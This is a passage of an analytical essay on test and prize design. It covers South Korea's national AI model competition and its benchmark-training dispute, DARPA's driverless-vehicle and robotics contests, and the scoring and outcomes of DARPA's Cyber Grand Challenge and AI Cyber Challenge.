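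Lee Seung-hyun argues that people who use a model are the first to notice failed calls to software tools, forgotten instructions or poor recovery from mistakes. That is plausible for common faults. But 234 people trying out four models would rarely encounter a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. None of the published criteria required evidence about such faults, so a team trying to avoid elimination had little reason to look for them.

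### The dispute over benchmark-targeted training

Before the second gate, people in the Korean AI industry alleged that some teams were training their models to suit the index. This practice, called benchmark-targeted training or "benchmaxxing", raises a model's score on a known benchmark without a matching gain in usefulness. A team can do this without seeing the test questions by finding the kinds of task its model does badly on, buying or making thousands of similar tasks, and training on them.

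AfterQuery, an American data company, offers a service of this kind. It measures a model's benchmark performance, finds the weak areas, and supplies data and training methods to improve them. *Ministry Considers Changes to Third Evaluation after "Benchmaxxing" Dispute* (Seo, 2026) reports that the company approached the teams around the time of ICML, a machine-learning conference held in Korea in July 2026, and suggested that its data and methods could raise their scores on particular benchmarks.

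AfterQuery later described itself on LinkedIn as the "sole data partner" for Motif 3 and advertised the model's results on four benchmarks. Seo (2026) reports in *Motif Chief Denies "Benchmaxxing"* that two of them were in the index at the time and a third had been in an earlier version. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, denied that the company had bought the data to raise its score. Lim said that AfterQuery sells data on many kinds of agent task (jobs that a model carries out in several steps with software tools), that a generally useful model has to be able to do them, and that its score will also rise if it becomes a better agent.

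Lim's explanation is reasonable, since agent tasks are a large part of what customers want from a model and make up 34% of the index. But outsiders cannot check it without the model's results from before and after training on the new data, including results on tasks unlike those AfterQuery supplied. One person in the industry told Seo that Motif should publish such figures in its technical report, and noted that SK Telecom had openly made a data company, Selectstar, part of its team.

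The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company replied that it had found no proof of systematic memorisation or overfitting (learning a test's peculiarities so closely that the gain does not carry over to other tasks), and the ministry left the scores unchanged. Four days before the result, Artificial Analysis had described its methods to Kim Mi-jeong for *Artificial Analysis Responds to "Benchmaxxing" Dispute* (2026). The company looks for unusual patterns in models' answers, reasoning, logs and scores, uses some of its own tests, and regularly changes the tests and their weights. It did not say whether it had ever found a case of overfitting, or what it would do if it did.

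Critics objected that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's outputs, which cannot reveal what data the developer used or how. The objection is stronger for targeted practice than for memorisation. A model that has memorised an answer may fail when the numbers in the question change, but targeted practice may not leave any such sign. Suppose a team trains a model on 5,000 simulated requests from bank customers because the index includes a banking test. The model will get better at handling them, and its answers will look like those of any competent model. Finding out whether it has also improved at handling insurance claims would require testing it on those separately.

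A hidden test set of unfamiliar tasks could do that. The ministry could also have asked the teams what they had trained on and why, since its experts had already read training logs at the first gate. Ryu said the experts' assessment had confirmed that the competition was fair, but did not say what the experts had checked.

Motif's scores are consistent with the suspicion but don't prove it. Its model ranked first on the index but last on NIA's test and in the ratings by experts and both groups of users. But the index uses only English, while NIA's test covers Korean, and Motif was only 0.7 points behind the leader on that test. The users also knew they were rating a little-known start-up. Lee Seung-hyun reports that Motif had bought datasets related to the index, but that nobody had established any misconduct. He thinks the incentive matters more than the company's intentions.

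The marking scheme gave teams a strong incentive to target the Artificial Analysis index. SK Telecom, in first place, finished 1.6 points ahead of LG, in third, and LG could have closed that gap by scoring between six and seven points higher on the index. Artificial Analysis changes its index to make it harder to target, but the ministry had announced in advance that the index would count for a quarter of the marks.

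LG seems to have partly resisted the incentive. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said after the result that LG had to make its model much larger to compete with the world's best, even if progress since the first stage looked slow (Ahn and Seo, 2026, *LG, SKT and Upstage Pass Second Gate of "National AI" Contest*). The company had the lowest index score and advanced because of its scores from experts and users. Lim had a reason to present the low index score as a deliberate choice. But if the index had been the only criterion, a team that made the same investment would have been eliminated before it saw the benefit.

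### The government's second thoughts

Motif accepted its elimination, then objected nine days later (Yoo, 2026, *Motif Reverses Itself Nine Days after Accepting Result*). It asked for detailed marks and a reassessment but said it did not want a place in the third stage. The ministry published every team's marks that evening. It had withheld them because naming the leaders after the first gate had raised those firms' reputations more than their scores justified and risked stigmatising the others. The ministry promised to decide on the objection within 15 days. Motif did not return to the competition, and in November only LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were preparing for the third evaluation.

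On the day Motif objected, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon asked whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changes every three to six months. *Bae to Review Evaluation Method* (Seo, 2026) reports that Kim Kyung-man, a senior official, said developers' attention had shifted to agents, difficult reasoning and coding during the second evaluation. For the third evaluation, the ministry would agree on a "moving target" with the teams.

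A target that keeps changing is harder to train for and less likely to become outdated, but the teams that have to meet it will help set it. According to Seo's report on the ministry's review, they want benchmarks to count for less in the third evaluation. The dispute over Motif gives them a good argument, but the change would also help whichever team expects to do worst on benchmarks.

The government is also planning a larger project. Bae told parliament in October that it had considered asking the two eventual winners to build a "frontier" model, one able to compete with the world's best. Each would have received at least 10,000 GPUs instead of about 1,000. *Frontier AI Not Ordered by President, Bae Says* (Seo, 2026) reports that the government dropped the idea because it feared accusations of favouring particular companies. It now intends to choose the developers through a separate call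 and to buy shares in the venture instead of awarding grants. The plan before parliament combined 5 trillion won of public money with 11 trillion from private investors. The existing competition has already cost 200 billion won, according to The Herald Economy's *National AI Project under Review after 200 Billion Won* (2026).

Such changes make it harder for a team to plan. In Manso's model, a team will try a slow but promising method only if it trusts the funder to reward success later. The Korean teams cannot be sure how valuable a final place will be, because the largest sums may go to somebody else. One advantage of buying shares over paying for a high mark is that the state would earn a return only if customers paid for the product.

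Not many customers have chosen the Korean models yet. On 30 September Bae wrote that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Seo (2026) reports in *National AI Project Will Continue, Bae Says* that he wanted the competition's next goal to be AI that people choose to use, not just a few more benchmark points.

*How Should the Third Evaluation Work?* (Seo, 2026) describes academics' proposals to test for that goal by measuring response times, running costs, success with software tools and results in field trials. One executive wanted a record of the exact model and software that users had tried, so that others could repeat the test. Lee Seung-hyun recommends measuring how often a model completes set tasks. The ministry would learn more about reliability from any of these than from a user's general impression.

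The ministry was also considering hiding company and model names from users, according to *Third Evaluation May Hide Developers' Names* (Kim Dong-won, 2026). It had resisted this earlier because users can sometimes identify a model by asking it questions. That is a poor reason to tell everyone the name, since many users would not try to find out.

On 26 November the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which helps run the competition, said it had settled the general approach to the third evaluation. According to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *Agency Head Says Fixes to Evaluation Are under Discussion*, the evaluation will probably keep the broad framework of the first two, with a more thorough expert review and fairer user testing, but the agency would not say whether the user testing would be blind. The teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the ministry plans to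 finish choosing between them in mid-February.

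## DARPA's driverless vehicles and robots: from contract demonstrations to prize races

South Korea's ministry has kept the same form of payment while arguing over the test. DARPA changed both the payment and the test in trying to get a self-driving vehicle. In 1984 it hired a contractor and required a series of public demonstrations. Twenty years later it offered a prize to the team whose robot crossed the desert fastest.

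### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was the showpiece of Strategic Computing, the programme under which DARPA also returned to speech recognition. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that ambitious military applications would pull research along. *Strategic Computing*, a history by Roland with Philip Shiman (2002), describes how DARPA set the timetable. Clint Kelly, who ran the project, asked computer vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, found their answers far too conservative, and added about 20%. When they objected, he accepted an easier schedule, which they still thought was too hard.

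In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract, with an optional second phase worth another $6 million. The targets in the table come from *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (1985), by the company's engineers Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues. The results come from Roland and from the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

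| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of smooth road at 5 km/h, at least 75% of it by vision | 1,016 m at an average of 3.5 km/h, 86% by vision |
| November 1985 | 5 km at 10 km/h with sharp corners, all by vision | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
| 1986 | 20 km at 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles on the road | 10 km/h over 4 km |
| 1987 | 10 km across country at 5 km/h | First cross-country drive in August; in November, up to 20 km/h on a road, and up to 8 km/h around plastic bins |

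The program kept to its demonstration dates more closely than to its performance targets. DARPA counted the first demonstration as a success even though the vehicle was slower than the schedule required. It reached 20 km/h a year later than planned.

The May 1985 demonstration was a late addition to the schedule, six months before the first one planned. Roland suggests that DARPA may have wanted something to show during budget hearings in Congress. The research contracts meant to supply the vision software had barely started. CMU received its contract in January 1985, and MIT received its contract in August, three months after the vehicle's first public run. Martin Marietta therefore built the vehicle mostly from off-the-shelf parts.

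Detecting the road was much harder than expected. Tree shadows, patches of new asphalt and low autumn sun on polished pebbles all caused the vehicle to misread the road. The University of Maryland's first road-following program worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. Its replacement was fast but assumed that the ground was flat. A third version handled hills but failed on curves, and a fourth fixed this but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

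Under these conditions the company worked increasingly on whatever the next demonstration required. After the first demonstration, its engineers wrote that "too much time was wasted doing things not appropriate to proof of concept". Another contractor's obstacle-avoidance software was so specialised that it worked on roads but not in a parking lot. In the two months before one demonstration, the company ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the whole track. According to the National Research Council, the organisers chose cross-country routes without obstacles too small for the sensors to detect. The reported speeds are therefore weak evidence of how the vehicle would have performed on unfamiliar ground.

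DARPA had also promised university researchers that they could test their own software on the ALV, but the vehicle was rarely available, and its computers did not run Unix, the operating system the researchers used. The emphasis on speed also pushed aside research that was best done slowly, such as work on dividing an image into road and background.

Roland traces much of this pressure to publicity. Kelly invited reporters to watch the vehicle, and DARPA could not risk an embarrassing failure in its best-known project. The case is therefore better evidence about frequent public demonstrations than about milestone payments.

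CMU offers a rough comparison. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, worried from the start that demonstrations would crowd out experiments, and he backed CMU's proposal for its own test van, the Navlab. The van first moved at 10 centimetres per second. With no annual speed target, CMU could develop slow methods and wait for faster computers. Dean Pomerleau, a CMU student, then built ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive. The National Research Council credits it with raising road speeds from 20 km/h to over 80 km/h by 1991. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that in 1995 a later Navlab drove itself for 98% of the way from Washington to San Diego. CMU had more experience with vision than Martin Marietta, and much better computers by the end, so freedom from demonstrations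 explains only part of the difference.

In November 1987, the day after the ALV's best performance, a review panel visited the site. Takeo Kanade of CMU praised the company's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and turned the vehicle into a shared test bed costing $3 million to $4 million a year. Few researchers came to use it, and the army had never asked for such a vehicle, so dropping the demonstrations did not make the ALV useful. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

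Roland concludes that the ALV stifled the technology it was supposed to advance, but the Good Science Project thinks it may have done more for the underlying research than Strategic Computing's two other applications combined. Roland's conclusion fits how Martin Marietta spent its time. But the outdoor failures taught the field something that laboratory work had missed, and DARPA might have learned it more cheaply with one demonstration every two years.

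### Two races across the desert

In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA decided to pursue this goal by offering prizes. The table summarises its three races.

| Race | Prize money | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004, desert | $1 million | 142 miles in 10 hours | 15 | 0 | CMU, about 7 miles |
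| October 2005, desert | $2 million | 132 miles in 10 hours | 23 | 5, one of them over the time limit | Stanford, 6 hours 53 minutes |
| November 2007, streets | $3.5 million, shared by the first three | About 60 miles in 6 hours | 11 | 6 | CMU, 4 hours 10 minutes |

DARPA (2004) called the first race a success even though nobody won. The results of the 2005 race, held only 19 months later, supported that claim, as all but one of the 23 vehicles went further than the best vehicle of 2004.

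Teams in the two desert races covered their own expenses, which the rules forbade them to charge to a government contract. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) puts its own spending on the 2005 race at about $7.8 million, plus the $2 million prize. The first phase of the ALV had cost over $13 million in 1980s dollars. This comparison understates the total cost of the race because it leaves out what the teams and their sponsors spent. The 43 semi-finalist teams alone had more than a thousand members.

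DARPA did more to test reliability in 2005 than it had with the ALV. It used videos and site visits to cut 195 applicants to 43, then tested those 43 on a 2.5-mile course with a tunnel that blocked satellite signals. Twenty-three finished the course at least once, but only five finished all three runs. The teams that did well there also tended to do well in the desert race, which suggests that their results on the test course weren't just luck.

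The race gave teams a strong reason to prevent breakdowns. Suppose a vehicle has fatal faults at random, on average once every 132 miles. Its chance of finishing the 132-mile course is e⁻¹, or 37%. To finish nine times out of ten, it would need to average about 1,250 miles between faults. Because a team had to finish to win, a single score covered both performance and reliability. In the multitask model, this arrangement protects unmeasured effort. However, one clean run is weak evidence of reliability. By the 3/n rule, a vehicle that completes 132 miles without a fault could still have one every 44 miles.

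### Preparing the route and learning the terrain

Each team received the exact route two hours before its start. DARPA had barred teams from the area since July, so nobody could rehearse. It also set speed limits, from 10 mph on dangerous stretches to 40 mph on a dry lake bed.

CMU used the two hours to put as much human judgement as possible into its two vehicles, Sandstorm and H1ghlander. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, staff marked gates, washouts and underpasses as slow and paved roads as fast, and at least four people checked each segment. Team leader William "Red" Whittaker then set finishing times of 7.0 hours for Sandstorm and 6.3 hours for H1ghlander, and the software adjusted the speeds to match. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (2005) reports that Sandstorm finished in 7 hours 5 minutes, close to plan.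 H1ghlander, which lost engine power during the race, took 7 hours 14 minutes, almost an hour longer than planned.

Stanford put more effort into software that could assess terrain on its own. Its vehicle, Stanley, was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range finders, a camera and radar. The lasers measured the shape of the ground nearby. The software learned what safe ground looked like in the camera image, then searched for similar ground beyond the lasers' range, which let the vehicle drive faster. Because the software kept learning, it could adapt when the road changed from pale dust to dark gravel.

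Stanford's team aimed to build a vehicle that could finish the 2005 race in the time allowed, according to its technical paper, which DARPA appended to its report. The team had a complete prototype driving in the desert by December 2004, ten months before the race. It also gave testing to a separate group from the people who wrote the software, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise.

Stanford won by about 11 minutes in seven hours, which is too small a margin to show that learning beats preparation. CMU's H1ghlander would probably have won without its engine trouble. CMU's approach suited the rules, and an army convoy with a good map and two hours' notice could copy it, but it would have helped less on a route that nobody had surveyed. Driverless taxis now use both methods, combining detailed maps made in advance with software that learns to recognise what the maps leave out.

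The desert course had no ordinary traffic, and DARPA staff followed each vehicle with a remote stop switch. In its report, DARPA claimed the race proved that vehicles could cross rough country at useful speeds, but acknowledged that driving safely in all environments, especially close to people, remained unsolved.

### The Urban Challenge

DARPA moved the third race to the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California. Vehicles had to obey California traffic law while merging, parking, giving way at junctions and sharing the road with each other and with professional drivers in ordinary cars. Judges could remove a vehicle for dangerous driving, so a car could not win by driving fast but recklessly. DARPA also offered eleven teams up to $1 million each towards development, which partly solved the usual problem that prizes pay nothing until the end.

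CMU's car, Boss, finished about 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's, and Virginia Tech came third. Judges removed five of the eleven starters, including a large truck that stopped just short of a building.

The best-known accident was a slow collision between the cars from MIT and Cornell. Cornell's car had been stopping and starting, and MIT's car tried to pass it. MIT's software treated the slow-moving car as a stationary obstacle, so it did not allow for Cornell's car moving off again, and it cut in too soon. Both cars went on to finish. The two teams later analysed the crash together and published their findings.

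No desert race could have exposed this fault, because it arose when a vehicle had to guess what another driver was about to do. DARPA had improved its test by adding other drivers, but it still left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

### Robots that fell over

DARPA's next big robot contest, the Robotics Challenge, was about disasters like the 2011 one at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. In the finals in June 2015, 23 teams competed for $3.5 million, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). Each robot had an hour to attempt eight tasks, on its own power and with a deliberately poor radio link to its operators. The tasks, worth one point each, included driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs.

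Only three teams completed all eight tasks, The Robot Report noted, so time decided their order. *DRC-Hubo Humanoid Dominates DARPA Finals* (Crowe, 2015) reports that the South Korean team KAIST won $2 million with a time of 44 minutes 28 seconds.

Most people remember the falls. One robot opened a door, paused, and toppled over. Gizmag reported that a fallen robot had to stand up unaided or take a ten-minute penalty, and that only CHIMP, from CMU, got up on the first day. The penalty was lenient, since KAIST could have taken one and still finished within the hour, while a robot that needs people to pick it up in a radioactive building has failed.

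DARPA also ranked each team on the better of two runs, a day apart. A team with a 30% chance of a perfect run each day would have a 51% chance of at least one, but only a 9% chance of two. Best-of-two scoring therefore favours a robot that sometimes completes every task over one that reliably completes nearly all of them.

In the contest, CHIMP's operators went as fast as they could. Their robot had two very different runs, fell, and took third prize. The team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and CMU (WPI-CMU) aimed to complete tasks and ignored the clock, ending its first run about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit. It won no prize, although its robot performed almost identically on both days and never fell.

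*No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes the WPI-CMU team's method. When the controller detected signs of a coming failure, it stopped the robot and let an operator take over. During a rehearsal, the robot's head cage caught on a door frame as it stepped sideways. The software detected an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground until a person could intervene.

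The same team asked its rivals what had gone wrong for them, and *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports the answers. All of the top six teams had made major operator errors that led to a fall, a failed task or a long delay. The review found no robot that fell because it was moving too fast. Time pressure instead led the operators to make mistakes, despite months of practice.

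Small differences from practice also caused trouble. KAIST struggled with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had trained with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. Three teams had software bugs that they missed despite long testing in replicas of the course. WPI-CMU's robot typically ran for hours, or at most days, before some part failed.

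The reports were voluntary, and Atkeson and colleagues had an interest in showing that their cautious approach was right. But they also criticise themselves, admitting that they skipped most tasks at rehearsal for fear of a damaging fall. They conclude that robotics had produced many convincing videos, yet most robots did badly once somebody else controlled the test. They considered none of the robots fit for a site like Fukushima. For a funder, this counts in favour of the contest, because it showed how unreliable the robots were, even though it rewarded reliability poorly.

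### From the races to driverless taxis

Atkeson and colleagues wondered whether reliable robots would need orders of magnitude more testing in the real world, and noted how expensive that would be. Driverless cars did need that much more testing. In 2009 Google started a project with Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson, the technical leader behind Boss. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the general public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge and 36 after the ALV contract.

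Other companies failed along the way, and some of the worst accidents involved pedestrians, whom the races had left out. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. In 2023 a car from General Motors' Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's taxis.

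Waymo's record is much better. Its published figures cover 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. The company reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo chose the comparison, but American companies must report such crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check much of the data.

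Those miles were too few to show whether driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The American road death rate is about 1.26 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a company's cars would have to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that their rate is lower, a distance equal to 1.8 million desert races.

Driverless cars still have trouble with rare situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that the child had minor injuries. Federal investigators opened an inquiry.

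### What the races contributed

People who credit the races with founding the industry can point to much more than Thrun and Urmson. Team DAD came twelfth in 2005, stopping after 26 miles, but it had built a rotating sensor with 64 lasers that scanned in every direction. The inventor's company, Velodyne, sold the sensor to most of the teams that finished in 2007, and it became standard equipment on experimental cars. As in DARPA's speech programme, the final ranking did not predict later influence well. A contract awarded to one team in advance would probably have gone to a different team.

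Driverless vehicles existed before the races. The Navlab crossed America ten years before Stanley won, and in the 1980s a German university had a van that drove itself at 100 km/h on the autobahn. The prizes added competition, publicity and a large group of engineers who had built complete vehicles and knew each other, and whom Google could then hire.

The objection that DARPA tested only the easiest part is also largely right. Its courses were closed, its longest race lasted a day, and no car had to drive past a child. Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round in February 2026, thousands of times the largest prize. The company paid for the long work on rare failures because it planned to operate the cars itself and would lose its business if they proved dangerous. DARPA could stop at a working prototype because private investors were willing to pay for the rest. Without such investors,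 a funder would have to pay for that work too.

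## The AI Cyber Challenge: a prize with penalties for errors

DARPA's vehicle races mostly rewarded teams for reaching the finish. In two contests on computer security, the agency also penalized mistakes. Each team had to build software to find and repair security flaws in other programs without human help. Under the 2016 rules, most teams lost more points by repairing programs than they gained. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, had much smaller penalties for errors, and the winning team came first largely because its system kept working.

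### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

More than 100 teams entered the earlier contest, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, as the winner. Xandra, from the company TECHx, came second, and Mechanical Phish, from the university hacking group Shellphish, came third. The prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* (Kerner, 2016).

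Each system had to defend its own copies of small network programs, called services, while trying to break into its rivals' copies. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they and the other organisers scored every service in each of 96 rounds:

score = availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if a repaired service failed functional tests, ran slowly or used too much memory.
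- Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service during the round, and 1 if any rival did.
- Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals' copies the system broke into.

The organisers multiplied the three parts of the score so that no team could win by doing well at only one. A team that switched off a service would make it perfectly secure but score nothing for it. Installing a repair also took the service offline for one round, so the team scored nothing for it in that round. The organisers wanted to imitate the harm that downtime does in practice, and the pause also gave rivals time to inspect the repaired program.

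This rule made it sensible to wait. A system that installed a perfect repair before any attack lost the 2 points that the service would have earned in the offline round. A system that waited lost nothing unless a rival broke in. It then lost 1 point for every round under attack, plus the 2 points for the repair. If p is the chance of a break-in and a is the number of rounds that the attack lasts, waiting is better when

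p(2 + a) < 2

Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 services, so p was about 0.24, and waiting was better than repairing unless an attack lasted more than about six rounds. Real repairs also often slowed the service, which was another reason to wait.

### What the teams learned about repairing software

According to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), the Shellphish team had considered repairing a service only if its own system had found a way to break into it, reasoning that rivals would probably find one too. A few hours before the final, encouraged by how well its repairs worked, the team decided to install every repair as soon as it was ready. It later concluded that it would have finished first without this decision.

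The table compares the actual scores with the team's simulations. It also shows what a system that did nothing would have scored, which the security researcher fuzyll (2016) calculated in *the only winning move*.

| System and strategy | Points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish, repairing only where it had found an attack | 271,506 | Team's simulation |
| Mayhem (first place) | 270,042 | Actual score |
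| Mechanical Phish, never repairing | 267,065 | Team's simulation |
| Xandra (second place) | 262,036 | Actual score |
| A system that did nothing | 258,500 | fuzyll's calculation |
| A system that did nothing | 255,678 | Team's simulation |
| Mechanical Phish, always repairing (third place) | 254,452 | Actual score |

A system that neither attacked nor repaired anything would therefore have come third and won $750,000. This calculation may slightly overstate its score because, as fuzyll points out, some attacks that failed against repaired services might have worked against unrepaired ones.

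Mayhem itself did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because of a fault, and still won. Slides for ISSISP (2017), a summer school on software security, rank it first of the seven systems for availability but only sixth for both security and evaluation. The slides also estimate that Mechanical Phish's defences gained it about 13,000 points on services that rivals had attacked successfully, but lost it about 25,000 on services that nobody broke into. By the same estimates, only Mayhem and Xandra gained more points than they lost through their defences.

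Several teams had anticipated the problem. In interviews after the final, some told Price and colleagues that the lost round had led them to postpone repairs and avoid repairing any service twice. One system generally repaired a service only after a break-in, while another repaired all but three of its services whether or not anyone had attacked them. Brumley (2018), who heads ForAllSecure, writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that the builders had to learn how to patch vulnerable applications "or not".

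Some penalty for repairs was necessary. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) argues that a simple change to a program can easily block an attack, so attacking would have been nearly pointless if repairs carried no penalty. The more serious fault was that teams in the final lost no points for flaws that no rival exploited. The organisers had planted a flaw in every service, but a team could leave about three-quarters of the services unrepaired without losing points.

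The qualifying round in 2015 had not allowed this. The organisers tested each repaired program against attacks they had prepared, and a team scored zero for any program that didn't stop at least one. They dropped these attacks from the final because they expected the attacks to fail against programs that teams had altered. Price and colleagues acknowledge that keeping them might have given teams more reason to make repairs. fuzyll still considers the design sound and thinks the result shows how weak the systems were. They were weak, but the final also gave DARPA little evidence of which repairs would have worked.

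The qualifying round penalized poor repairs heavily. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the company's system rewrote 94 of the 131 programs but finished ninth, two places too low to qualify. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, one of the teams that found the most flaws failed to qualify because its repairs performed badly.

DARPA also kept the formula for performance penalties secret so that teams could not exploit it, but some teams guessed the formula wrongly and designed their repairs around the guess. Price and colleagues now advise organisers to publish what they measure. Secrecy did not prevent gaming either. The organisers had padded each small program with an unnecessary document and calculation, so that a modest repair would not look like a huge increase in size or running time. Teams removed the padding and used the size and running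 time this saved to add general defences that masked flaws without correcting them.

### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA and ARPA-H began a contest based on real open-source software. Andrew Carney, the programme manager, called the cost and difficulty of finding bugs and creating appropriate patches a key bottleneck in software development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest, and teams could use their language models.

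Seven of 42 teams got through the semifinal in 2024, and each received $2 million. The final in the summer of 2025 offered $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third. As in the Urban Challenge, the finalists had some money before the final.

The most detailed account of the final is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). Some of them built the winning system and others helped to run the contest, so they had an interest in its reputation, but they also had access to the full database of results. The systems ran for about 143 hours, during which their builders could not intervene, even to restart one that had crashed. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and received 48 scored challenges from 24 software projects, including a web transfer tool and programs for reading medical and office documents. The organisers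 had planted 63 flaws, most written for the contest so that no language model could have seen them in training.

Unlike in 2016, DARPA published the whole scoring formula in advance and kept only the software secret. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) awarded up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, 6 for repairing it and 1 for correctly judging whether someone else's report of a flaw was true. A system could also earn a bonus for linking its own findings, such as by stating which repair fixed which flaw, but a wrong link turned the bonus into a deduction.

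Points for each finding fell steadily to half their starting value by the deadline:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

A repair submitted three hours into a 12-hour challenge therefore earned 6 × 0.875, or 5.25 points. Another hour of checking lowered the score by only 0.25 points, so it was worthwhile if it made the repair even modestly more likely to be right. In the six-hour challenges, an extra hour lowered the score by 0.5 points.

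DARPA also banned several ways to score points without doing useful work. Teams could not submit repairs that merely hid a flaw, such as stopping a program from releasing any memory because it released memory incorrectly. They also could not compare the contest software with the public version to see what the organisers had changed, which would have revealed many of the planted flaws at once.

### The accuracy multiplier

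DARPA multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the number of correct submissions divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. The table applies this to a team that earned 16 points by finding and repairing two flaws immediately.

| Share correct (r) | (1 − r)⁴ | Multiplier | Points kept out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 15.0 |
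| 0.4 | 0.1296 | 0.8704 | 13.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.4096 | 0.5904 | 9.4 |

A team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points. The organisers wanted to let teams experiment without flooding the scorer with guesses. The formula stops extreme guessing, since a team with one correct submission in a hundred would keep only 4% of its points. But it leaves a strong incentive to make doubtful submissions. Suppose the team in the table has made no errors and is considering another repair worth 6 points. If the repair is wrong, r falls to 0.8 and the team loses 0.03 points, so the repair is worth submitting even with a one in 200 chance of success. After four errors, it is still worth submitting if the chance of success is above about 8%.

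A repair that stopped the crash but failed the functional tests earned nothing, though it did not count as an error and so left r unchanged. DARPA reasoned that programmers normally run such tests before accepting a change and ask for another attempt if one fails. This rule is fair when the tests are good, but it leaves whoever maintains the software to catch broken repairs.

### How the final went

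The table combines the scoreboard in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* with figures from Zhang and colleagues. The final scores already account for the points lost to errors.

| Team | Final score | Submissions correct | Points lost to errors | Repairs counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 0.4 | 84% of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 0.6 | 79% of 24 |
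| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 16.3 | 32% of 63 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 13.5 | 23% of 60 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 0.1 | 100% of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 0.3 | 75% of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 1.1 | 33% of 3 |

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin mainly because its system kept running. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their systems showed no activity after the third and fourth phases respectively. Lacrosse's system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of computing resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug found more flaws than anyone except Team Atlanta, but scored only 14 points for repairs because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted them. Team Atlanta's system also had a fault, which kept it from working on any challenges based on one Java project.

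Competitors did not need especially clever software in the later phases. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. Given proof of each flaw, one simple AI agent correctly repaired 31 and another repaired 33. Many of the flaws the fuzzer could find came in the later phases, when several systems had stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

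That estimate is plausible but probably a little generous, because the researchers tested each technique under ideal conditions. A contest system also had to divide its computers among dozens of tasks, recognise duplicate findings and handle software that took eight minutes to build. These demands caused many of the failures. Together, the finalists still found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, mostly thanks to language models.

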